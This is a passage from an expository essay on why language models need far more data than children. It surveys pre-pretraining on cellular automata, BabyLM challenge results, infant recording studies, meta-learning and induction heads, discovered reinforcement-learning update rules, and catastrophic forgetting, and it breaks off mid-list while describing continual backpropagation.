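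Patel suggests that evolution found good loss functions and good settings for learning, such as how quickly connections should change. Patel reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the loss functions the more important discovery. Innate reward functions, which make some outcomes pleasant and others painful, could also help. If a baby finds faces rewarding to look at, the genome needs to encode only a crude face detector and a reward. The baby will then spend thousands of hours looking at people and learn the rest from them. This would take very little space in the genome and would also improve the data, because the child would keep looking at whatever was most worth learning about. The idea is plausible, but nobody has a full list of these rewards or has shown that they account for most of the difference in data efficiency between humans and machines.

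### The data needed for each added skill

Patel has another objection to the evolutionary defence. If pretraining on trillions of tokens does only what evolution and childhood do for a person, a pretrained model should learn like an educated adult, and Patel argues that it doesn't. An educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, but AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers and marking guides and to explain their reasoning. For example, Patel found job listings for specialists who would turn old documents into polished Word files.

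*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies with examples of in-context learning. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from a single example. It can use an unfamiliar software library after reading the documentation once, and it adopts a codebase's conventions within a session. For this kind of learning, pretraining does seem to supply a strong prior. Patel's example of learning a programming language is a poor one because a model can make a good start on a new language from its manual.

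Patel's argument is stronger for skills that a model must perform reliably and keep after the session ends. Companies would have little reason to pay experts if a page of instructions worked as well. Still, their spending doesn't show how little data would be enough. A company that will sell a skill to millions of customers can afford to cover rare cases and remove the last few errors. Professionals who reach that standard have usually practised for years.

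### Installing a prior cheaply

If a small prior can save a lot of data, developers might be able to give one to a language model before it reads any text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with cellular automata, grids in which each cell changes according to its own state and its neighbours', as in Conway's Game of Life. Each grid was 12 by 12, with ten possible states per cell, and a small neural network with random weights set the rule for each sequence of grids. The researchers cut the grids into tokens and trained the model to predict the next token. Because every sequence had a different rule, the model could predict well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

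The model trained on 164 million of these automaton tokens, a stage called pre-pretraining, and then on ordinary text. With three billion parameters, it reached the same level about 1.6 times faster than a model that started from scratch, using roughly 61 billion tokens instead of 98 billion. Each automaton token therefore saved more than 200 tokens of text. In a separate test, 164 million automaton tokens prepared the model better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier tokens. This suggests that the model had learned a general way to infer a rule from earlier tokens. The gains on reasoning tests were modest. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 tries at each, the score rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

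Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, tested the idea on a smaller model and a small collection of English, Dutch and Chinese text. They first trained the model on piano music, artificial grammars, cellular automata or protein sequences. The best of these let it reach the same loss with about 60% of the tokens, close to the saving Lee and colleagues found. But despite the lower loss, the model did not reliably do better on tests of grammar and comprehension. Training first on random numbers also lowered the loss slightly, so part of the benefit may come simply from starting weights that make training easier. Lee and colleagues checked for this by copying some simple statistics of the trained weights into a new model, and training first on automata still worked better.

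The two experiments gave different results on whether ordinary text would have been a better preparation. Veitsman and colleagues found that extra English text beat every other kind of data by a wide margin. A likely reason is that their model had little text to learn from, so more of it was valuable, while the model in the other experiment would be trained on billions of tokens anyway. If so, artificial data would help least when language is scarce, which is when a child's efficiency is most impressive. The savings are also small next to the difference between people and models. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 25 separate 1.6-fold improvements, multiplied together.

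## Training language models on a child's supply of words

Researchers can give a model only as many words as a child gets and see what it learns, rather than comparing a child with a model that has read 100,000 times as much. The BabyLM challenge, an open contest, has done this every year since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child encounters by the age of 13, or on at most 10 million in a harder track. The organisers hope to find methods that also save data in larger models, and to produce models realistic enough to help explain how people learn language. The best entries have come fairly close to people on basic grammar, but they do little better than guessing on some simple questions about what a text describes.

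### What the models read and how researchers test them

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard 100-million-word collection, which has about 28 million words of conversation with young children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the Simple English Wikipedia and 8 million from adult conversations. Entrants may use other text instead if they stay within the 100-million-word limit.

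They may also train the model on the same text repeatedly. Since 2025 the rules have capped this at about ten passes, so a model in the larger track can train on a billion words, counting repeats. That is ten times a child's total, but only about 1/30,000 of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one small way that makes one ungrammatical, as in "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the human score at about 90% for individuals and 96% for the combined answers of 20 people.

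Other tests cover words and meaning. One takes an invented verb, "veed", and compares the probabilities the model gives to the past tenses "veeded", "ved" and "vode" with people's preferences. In the entity tracking test, a text describes objects moving between boxes, and the model has to pick the contents of one box from five options. For a group of tasks called GLUE, researchers first fine-tune the model on up to 10,000 examples, such as pairs of sentences that do or don't mean the same thing. Since 2025 the contest has also scored how much models resemble people, by checking whether they give low probabilities to the words people read slowly and whether they learn words in the same order as children.

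### The 2023 and 2024 rounds

ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won in 2023. It is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. In a standard network of this kind, each layer receives the sum of the previous layer's input and output. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers, so it can draw more on the useful ones.

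According to *BabyLM Challenge Findings*, the winning design beat Llama 2 70B on three of four evaluations, even though Meta had trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, about 20,000 times the BabyLM limit. However, the evaluations mostly tested grammar and sentence classification, and did not cover most of what people use large models for.

Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next token. These tasks normally need different networks. Charpentier and Samuel trained one network on both by making it predict each hidden word at the position just before it, as a next-token predictor does.

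| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50% |
| GPT-2 design, next-token prediction only | 100 million | 75% |
| ELC-BERT (2023 winner) | 10 million | 80% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT (2024 winner) | 100 million | 86% |
| One person | | about 90% |
| Combined answers of 20 people | | 96% |

Training GPT-BERT on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points, so the model had learned most of its grammar from the first 10 million words. Bazin and colleagues find the same pattern across several other studies.

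GPT-BERT's training was less like a child's than its word count suggests. Only a third of its text came from the BabyLM collection, and about a tenth of the text was speech to children. The rest of the text was educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages. A large language model wrote those passages, so GPT-BERT benefited indirectly from a much larger training set. The 2024 BabyLM challenge also didn't limit how many times a model could reread its text, and models that made more passes did better.

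### The 2025 round

The organisers introduced the cap on rereading in 2025, partly because they considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child. They also retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules, on the standard text, as a baseline for entrants to beat. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on the language tests:

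| Track | Best entry | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text and images | BitMar | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Learning from a teacher model | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |

In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's design. Simple Diffusion, a masked model trained to restore text with varying amounts missing, did beat an ordinary GPT-2 design, which scored 55.4. AMLM-Hard-Decay also fills in hidden words, but it tracks which words it predicts poorly and hides those more often, so it uses less of its limited training text on words it already predicts well. BLM is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes endings to stories, and a larger Llama model scores them for coherence, readability and creativity.

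Some entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, but all of them fell short of people on the GLUE tasks. Models that did better on the language tests also tended to behave more like people, except in the 10-million-word track. There, AMLM-Hard-Decay scored 8.4 for human-likeness, compared with 19.8 for the plain GPT-2 design. MoEP, a network divided into specialised parts, had the best score in that track, 31.5, and was especially good at matching the order in which children learn words.

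### The 2026 round

The organisers held the fourth round alongside the EMNLP language-processing conference in Budapest in October 2026. They added a track in which models learn from a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. They dropped the separate tracks for images and teacher models, which had attracted few entrants and produced no model better than those trained on text alone.

On 8 September, before the workshop, an entry by Yang, Zhu and colleagues led the public leaderboard for the 10-million-word track, according to their paper *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, and the best entry from another team averaged 41.80. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine designed, trained and analysed the model, while people supplied the goals and the computers.

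Qiushi Engine paired passages with short rewordings and used the words this saved to add about 20% more pairs. Late in training, it hid more of the words near each target, so the model had to use information from further back. This change added less than 0.2 points compared with ordinary extra training.

Another experiment from the same project compared models trained on exact repeats of passages with models trained on each passage and a rewording. The researchers measured how much access to the original passage helped each model predict words in a rewording, counting only words that the original did not contain. Compared with a model trained on neither kind of pair, training on rewordings increased this benefit by 0.80 units of loss, which corresponds to multiplying the right word's probability by about 2.2. Training on exact repeats reduced the benefit by 0.81. Most of the effect disappeared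 when the two versions were too far apart for the model to process together. Children hear the same things said in many ways, so ordinary conversation may teach them more per word than rereading does, though nobody has tested this on children.

The ten entries that Yang and colleagues list scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a test of grammar. They scored 17% to 29% on entity tracking, which requires following where things are, and 36% to 41% on everyday physical common sense. Guessing would give 20% and 37.5% on those two tests. A model can therefore learn some grammar while doing little or no better than guessing at the other two tasks.

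Models trained on 100 million words did better on grammar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best posted scores in September as 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, with separate tests for each language. One promising idea is to let the model learn where to divide words while it trains, instead of fixing the tokens beforehand. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), this raised a masked model's BLiMP score from 74% to 78% and its average over six tests from 49.4 to 53.7, compared with an average of 42.9 for guessing.

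None of these English scores reaches GPT-BERT's 86% from 2024. The cap on rereading accounts for some of the difference, and entrants now also have to do well on many other measures. But no entrant has found a way to close the remaining gap in grammar.

### Ordering the text and adding pictures

Many entrants have tried to imitate how a child's input changes with age through curriculum learning, in which a model reads easy text first and harder text later. They have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and how deeply phrases are nested. Curriculum learning was the most popular approach in 2025, but Bazin and colleagues conclude that ordering text by hand has not consistently improved scores. Methods that choose training material based on the model's progress have worked better. AMLM-Hard-Decay does something similar by hiding the words the model predicts poorly.

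Training on speech to children hasn't reliably helped either, though parents' short sentences and repetition might seem well suited to teaching language. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of either child conversation or Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score. In another study, models did better with a child-oriented collection than with Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children may learn from information in speech that isn't available to a text model, such as whether the speaker is their caregiver.

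Adding pictures has been even more disappointing. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* describes a collection of text and images that the organisers added in 2024, but no entry beat their image baselines in that round or the next. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on both tend to do worse on language-only tests. Entrants had to use image data that the organisers had already processed, which may have held them back. Captions also take up part of the word limit that could have gone to conversation or stories. Still, these results don't support the idea that language models need so much text mainly because they can't see.

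### Learning from one child's recordings

Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video with speech covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period.

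The model had one network for images and another for transcribed speech. Training made the two networks' outputs more similar when a frame and an utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they did not. If "ball" often occurs while a ball is in view, the outputs for the word and for images of balls gradually become similar. Nobody labelled the objects, and many utterances had nothing to do with what the camera showed.

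In the main test, the model was given a word and had to choose the matching picture from four frames of the child's own video. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With clean photographs of objects it had not seen before, its accuracy fell to about 35%. So it learned many everyday nouns but did not generalise them very well. Unlike a baby, it received the speech already transcribed and divided into words, which made that part of its task easier.

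In Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, the psycholinguist Evan Kidd, who was not involved in the study, calls it an elegant demonstration that infants may not need much specialised built-in machinery to learn words. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalisations. This seems right for a few dozen common nouns, but the study gives no evidence about grammar or reasoning.

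A much larger project has since recorded infants at home over roughly their first 1,000 days. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes, for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that Uri Hasson's group at Princeton University trained a separate model on the sound from each of eight of the children.

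These models started from raw sound, without transcripts. One part of each model cut the speech into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict what came next. Each model heard its child's days in order and went over each day's recordings again at the end of that day, to imitate what sleep does for memory. After about a simulated year, the models could recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same rate as real children.

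Hasson's group also tested models with parts of this training removed. Models trained on only some of the recordings learned far fewer words, probably because a word has to come up many times before a model learns it. Models without the evening review learned words poorly even when trained on plenty of speech. These results are better evidence about a child's learning than most BabyLM results, because the data are one child's actual experience, in the order it happened. But the models were trained only on speech, so they learned to recognise words as sound patterns, without linking them to the things they name.

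The match with children's progress may also depend on the kind of model. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports in its title that the two differ. If children learn more words from each new stretch of speech as they grow, and text models do not, a similar vocabulary at one age would not mean that they learn in the same way.

Meta's *Leaderboard* for a newer contest, EgoBabyVLM, covers some of what these studies leave out. Models trained on head-camera video are tested with about 3,700 questions covering nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of sentence. The questions use only words from each model's own training data.

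### How much grammar must be innate

Some cognitive scientists care about these results even if the models never resemble children in other ways. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits countless grammars, yet children all settle on the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language that rule out most of the alternatives.

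Suppose a child is learning to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question. A simple rule moves the first "is" to the front, which gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question from short sentences such as "The dog is hungry", and children rarely hear the longer questions that would show which rule is correct.

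A standard language model has no built-in constraints specific to language. If one learned the correct grammatical rule from only the words available to a child, that would prove the words are enough for a learner without such constraints, even though the model has no body and no experience of dogs. A failure would prove much less, because a different model without innate grammar might still succeed.

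Bazin and colleagues find that the evidence so far is mixed. Models learn much of ordinary grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, from 10 million words, which weakens the case for innate knowledge of those parts of grammar. But they do badly on the rarer constructions that Chomsky's argument relies on. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a set of such sentences, and models hardly beat guessing on question formation even with 50 million words. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

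The rules that models pick up present a similar problem. In one test, researchers train a model on examples that fit both a rule about grammar (is the main verb in its "-ing" form?) and a rule about the surface of the text (does "the" come before "a"?). They then test it on examples that fit only one of the rules to see which it learned. The 2023 winner in the 100-million-word track slightly favored the grammatical rules, but most entries, including the winner in the 10-million-word track, relied on the surface rules.

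These results don't settle whether innate grammar is necessary, although some researchers have claimed that they refute Chomsky. The best scores come from masked models, which see the words on both sides of a gap and have usually read the text several times. A child hears each sentence from beginning to end, normally once, so even a perfect score from such a model would leave the question open.

### What a 13-year-old knows besides grammar

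A model with a perfect BLiMP score would still be much less capable than a 13-year-old who has heard the same number of words. The teenager can follow an argument, notice sarcasm, and do arithmetic. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study of whether small models recognise the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying enough. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

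Developers who want a model with a child's general knowledge still use far more text. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to five billion parameters only on material from the American primary-school curriculum, but this came to 88 billion tokens, nearly 900 times the BabyLM limit. More parameters, further training and examples in the prompt all improved the models' primary-school mathematics but helped little with problems from later school years. Li and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount of text that would work, so 88 billion tokens is not an estimate of what a model needs.

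The BabyLM models also lack the ability to pick up a task from examples without further training, which makes large models and people so adaptable. The organisers tried to replace fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, but models trained on so little text could not reliably learn that way. According to earlier work cited by Charpentier and colleagues, this in-context learning depends on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, at least 25 times the BabyLM limit.

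## How a system can learn to learn

A large model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although pretraining only taught it to predict text. The usual explanation is that pretraining is an accidental form of meta-learning, in which slow training on many tasks helps a system learn the next one quickly. If this is right, a model can use data very inefficiently during training and still learn new tasks from little data afterwards.

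### Two loops

A meta-learning system has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the system works on one task and improves as it sees more of that task's data. In the outer loop, a training procedure measures how well the system learned and adjusts it to do better on other tasks of the same general kind. These adjustments improve how the system learns instead of giving it the answers to a particular task.

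Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analysed the version closest to what language models do. A network with weights θ sees a series of observations from one task, x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, and predicts each before it arrives. The outer loop looks for the weights that minimise

*average over tasks of [ −ln p_θ(x₁) − ln p_θ(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p_θ(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}) ]*

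Each term is the loss on one prediction. The weights stay the same throughout a task, so the network can improve during the task only by using earlier observations.

The total error includes errors from early predictions as well as late ones. A network that needs 50 observations to work out a task makes about 50 poor predictions, while one that needs three makes about three. Minimising the total therefore favours networks that learn new tasks quickly, even if the training itself is extremely slow.

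In other kinds of meta-learning, the inner loop changes weights too, and the outer loop sets the starting weights or the rule for changing them.

### A bag of coins

Suppose a bag holds coins of every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, in equal numbers. A trainer draws a coin, tosses it 100 times and has a network predict each toss. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, throws the coin away and draws another. Memorising one coin's bias doesn't help the network predict the tosses of later coins.

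After many thousands of coins, a new one lands heads three times in a row. The network has met plenty of coins that started this way. Most of them favoured heads, and taking them all together, the fourth toss was heads 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the network's stated probability matches that frequency, so training pushes its prediction towards 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the same answer for this bag:

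*probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)*

Nobody programmed the formula into the network, and a different bag would have produced a different learner. The second bag in the table has only two kinds of coin, in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 25% of the time and the other 75%.

| Tosses so far | Best prediction of heads, every bias in the bag | Best prediction of heads, only 25% and 75% coins |
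|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 head | 67% | 62.5% |
| 3 heads | 80% | 73% |
| 3 heads, then 1 tail | 67% | 70% |
| 10 heads | 92% | 75% |

A network trained on the second bag never predicts heads with a probability above 75%, however many heads come up, because no coin in that bag had a higher chance of heads. The outer loop has given each network a prior that suits the bag it was trained on.

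This works in practice as well as in theory. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues compared meta-trained networks with exact Bayesian programs on prediction and gambling tasks. The networks and programs behaved alike, and their internal states matched closely enough for one to simulate the other approximately. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds two conditions: the network must be able to represent the Bayesian solution, and training must find it.

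Language models do something similar without special training on coins. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with a poor prior and then update it in roughly the right way with more flips. The flips also influenced the models more than a plain statement of the coin's bias did. *BayesBench* (2026) ran 100 flips at each of three biases. Predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became far too confident. Pretraining seems to produce a usable approximation to Bayes' rule, with errors that a network trained on coins would not make.

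### Why predicting text has this effect

Like a coin from the bag, each document has regularities of its own. One website's recipes might give every quantity in grams and then in ounces, a novel might have a character with an unusual surname, and a computer log might use an odd date format. A model that works out the pattern from the first few lines predicts the rest better. Training on trillions of tokens rewards this repeatedly, across documents that follow different rules, so the model gets practice at inferring whichever rule applies.

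Learning to learn helps only if the training data is varied enough. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave the same puzzle to people and to small versions of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Seven pictures and seven numbers alternated around a ring, with another picture in the middle. The right answer was always the number three steps clockwise from the picture in the ring that matched the middle one. A learner could discover this rule or memorise which number went with which picture.

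All the pictures were equally common in one condition, while in the most skewed condition one picture appeared in about nine trials in ten. The researchers then tested the rule with new pictures, and tested memory with familiar pictures whose match was missing from the ring. Guessing would score 10%.

| Learner and training | Rule, with new pictures | Memory, with familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|
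| People, equally common pictures | 86% | 7% |
| People, one dominant picture | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, equally common pictures | nearly 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, one dominant picture | about 10% | nearly 100% |

Both kinds of learner came to use the context when trained on varied data and to rely on memory when trained on repetitive data. The switch happened when the second most common picture appeared about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, with a few very common words and many rare ones. This may be why language models become good at both remembering and inferring, though text differs from the puzzle in many other ways. The network's design also matters. Two older kinds of network learned the training trials easily, but neither learned to apply the rule to new pictures.

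### The heads that continue a pattern

Each attention head in a transformer scores the earlier tokens for relevance and passes on information from those that score highest. The induction heads that were missing from models trained on as many words as a child encounters carry out the second step of a two-step circuit.

Suppose a story mentions "Marguerite Quill" on its first page. An attention head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "Quill" carries the information that "Marguerite" preceded it. When "Marguerite" appears again on page three, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position that has "Marguerite" recorded as its previous token, and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. The circuit works equally well for a name that has never appeared in print, so it is a general procedure rather than a stored fact.

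Researchers test what an attention head does by setting its output to zero. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with invented sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance level, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference.

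This is good evidence that the heads are necessary for copying patterns, but they do not work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. It also found that switching off the neighbouring block of the network, which processes each position separately, did at least as much damage as removing the best induction head.

Copying also leaves much of in-context learning unexplained. The prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" doesn't contain the answer, "late". Function-vector heads seem to handle such cases by carrying a compact representation of the task, here something like "give the opposite". *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in three models. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning from a few examples, while removing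 induction heads did more harm to prediction late in a long text. It is much less clear how these parts combine when a leading model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

### Practice at combining words

Developers can also run the outer loop on purpose. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that standard neural networks could not systematically recombine what they know, as people do. A child who learns the word "skip", for example, can immediately understand "skip twice" and "skip backwards". Brenden Lake, who later led the head-camera study of a single child, tried to answer them with meta-learning.

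In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people an invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" means red red red. "Wif blicket dax" means green red green, and "kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue red. After 14 examples, people had to translate ten new sentences, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue green red green.

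The network was a small transformer with 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 invented languages of this type, each with its own randomly generated rules, 14 examples and ten questions. Its weights then stayed fixed while it was tested on the language the people had learned.

| Learner | Correct answers | Correct when the answer was longer than any example |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.7% | 72.5% |
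| Network, answers sampled from its probabilities | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Network, most probable answers (best of ten training runs) | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4, then a leading model, got 58% on the same test, according to Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*. The close match between people and the sampled answers is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. The perfect score matters more because it shows that an ordinary network can be fully systematic after the right practice.

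The method also did well on two established tests of recombination. In one, a network sees the command "jump" only by itself, then must carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, while the meta-trained one got 0.22% wrong. But the meta-trained network failed every item that required longer outputs than it had practised, and every item with new and more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method succeeds when a new task resembles the practice tasks, and that meta-learning alone will not enable a standard network to handle tasks unlike them.

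Like the people, the network needed only 14 examples of the final language, but it had already gone through 1.4 million examples of other languages 50 times. The people came with years of experience using ordinary language and spent an average of 23 minutes on the whole experiment.

Researchers have since tried to get recombination from much less practice. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) describes a system that keeps a network's skills in separate components and models which component a task needs at each stage. After training on three simple memory and response tasks, the system took only a few trials to learn a fourth that combined parts of them. Three other methods with the same earlier training scored only 53% to 64% after 512 trials. But the researchers chose a fourth task that needed no new component.

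### New concepts or old ones

Sceptics argue that examples in a prompt only help a model retrieve something it learned in pretraining. The network trained on the bag with two kinds of coin behaves as they describe. With a fair coin, each head triples the odds it assigns to the 75% coin, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten for one side is typical, and the network then assigns nearly all the probability to either the 75% coin or the 25% coin. It cannot identify the coin as fair because it can only choose between the two kinds it was trained on.

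A broader training set can remove this limit. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small transformers on problems that required working out the hidden numbers linking some inputs to a result. Networks trained on only a few sets of these numbers treated every new problem as one of the old ones. Networks trained on more than roughly 16,000 sets could solve problems with numbers that weren't in their training data. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) accordingly treats selecting a known task and generalising to an unseen one as separate abilities. The new tasks still can't be totally unrelated to the old ones, as *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, and the same is true for any learner, including a person.

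The difference between selecting and acquiring also blurs when a learner can combine what it already has. The game-playing program EMPA chose among a vast number of possible rule sets, all built from a short list of effects and movements. Strictly speaking, it only selected, but nobody had written most of those rule sets down. A person who learns how a chess knight moves also combines familiar ideas, such as "two squares", "sideways" and "jump over".

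*CL-bench* (2026) tests models on material that pretraining can't have contained, including fictional legal systems and experimental data from which the model must extract the governing laws. The model has to learn this material from the prompt, using reasoning skills it already has. Models solved some of these tasks even in early 2026, and the best systems have since mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules they had to discover for themselves. These results are hard to reconcile with the strict claim that prompts only help a model recall what it already knows.

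A model can predict well and still understand less than its answers suggest. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) distinguishes answering a new question correctly from recovering the rule behind the examples. A model shown "3 → 9, 5 → 25" might answer "49" for 7 but be unable to state that the rule is squaring, or it might have learned a pattern that matches squaring only for small numbers. Asking for the rule as well as the answer is a better test than asking for the answer alone.

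There is good evidence that in-context learning can combine ideas a model already has in new ways. It is an open question whether it can produce an idea that no combination of the old ones could express, partly because it is hard to find a clear example of a person doing so in an afternoon. People usually take months or years to master a very unfamiliar way of thinking, and their brains change physically in that time.

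### Learning the learning rule

Reinforcement learning programs normally update their weights using equations that experts devised by trial and error. Google DeepMind researchers had a machine find the update rule instead, in work published in *Nature* in 2025 (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *disco rl*).

Many programs, called agents, each play in their own environment. A separate "meta-network" takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and sets the loss that the agent then reduces. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so its early losses don't help agents learn. The researchers calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later scores, and adjust it in the direction that raises them. Agents also make some predictions that have no assigned meaning, so the search can find a use for them. Some of these came to signal that a large reward was coming.

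Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked for new agents in two other collections of games. The researchers then added those collections to the search and got a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on three more games, including the notoriously complicated NetHack. Overall, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best existing ones. The search found better rules when it used more environments and more varied ones.

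This resembles Patel's suggestion that evolution supplied people with good loss functions rather than knowledge. It shows that a slow outer search can find such a thing and that the result carries over to new problems, but not that the result learns as fast as a person. The standard program in the EMPA study was far less efficient than people, so a rule can beat the standard ones and still learn more slowly than people do.

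The search also relied on human-designed games. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced them with 16 environments made from random neural networks. This produced a working rule in a single run, but it is unclear whether longer training would make the rule competitive. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the question of how Disco103 handles a teammate that is learning at the same time. Agents had learned alone during the search, so this task also lies outside the practice set.

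### What happens when the context ends

A model that has worked out the rules of a game in its context loses them when the context ends. It can save notes, as the ARC-AGI-3 contest entry did, but it then has to reread them every time, and some skills, such as playing the violin, are hard to write down. The model would have to change its weights to keep a skill the way a person does.

Training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, because the same weights store both. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, with one weight each, and its answer is the sum of the weights whose inputs are switched on. It has learned to answer 2 when A and B are both on, and both weights are 1. If it is then trained to answer 3 when only A is on, the first weight rises to 3, and the answer for A and B together becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but the new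 training doesn't change the second weight because B is off. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

The simplest remedy is rehearsal, mixing old examples in with the new ones. In the small network, training on both lessons leads to 3 and −1. Rehearsal works, but the developer has to store or recreate the old material and keep training on it. Another remedy is low-rank adaptation, which restricts the update to a small number of adjustable values so that the model changes less. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence for both. It also cites a finding that forgetting got worse as language models grew, so size alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

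### Keeping a network able to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also lose the ability to learn anything new, even when it doesn't need to keep its old skills. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this by training a network on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, and the later tasks were no harder than the early ones. At the start, the network got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, it was learning little better than a single-layer network, and with some settings worse. Many of its units had gone dormant or become duplicates of one another.

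Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a few steps to ordinary training:

1. After each normal update, estimate how useful every unit is, by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights and keeping a running average.
2. Every so often, pick the least useful unit in a layer, passing over any that are too new to judge.
3. Give that unit fresh random incoming weights, so that it can respond to something different.
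4. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that it doesn't disturb the network's answers until training finds a use for it.

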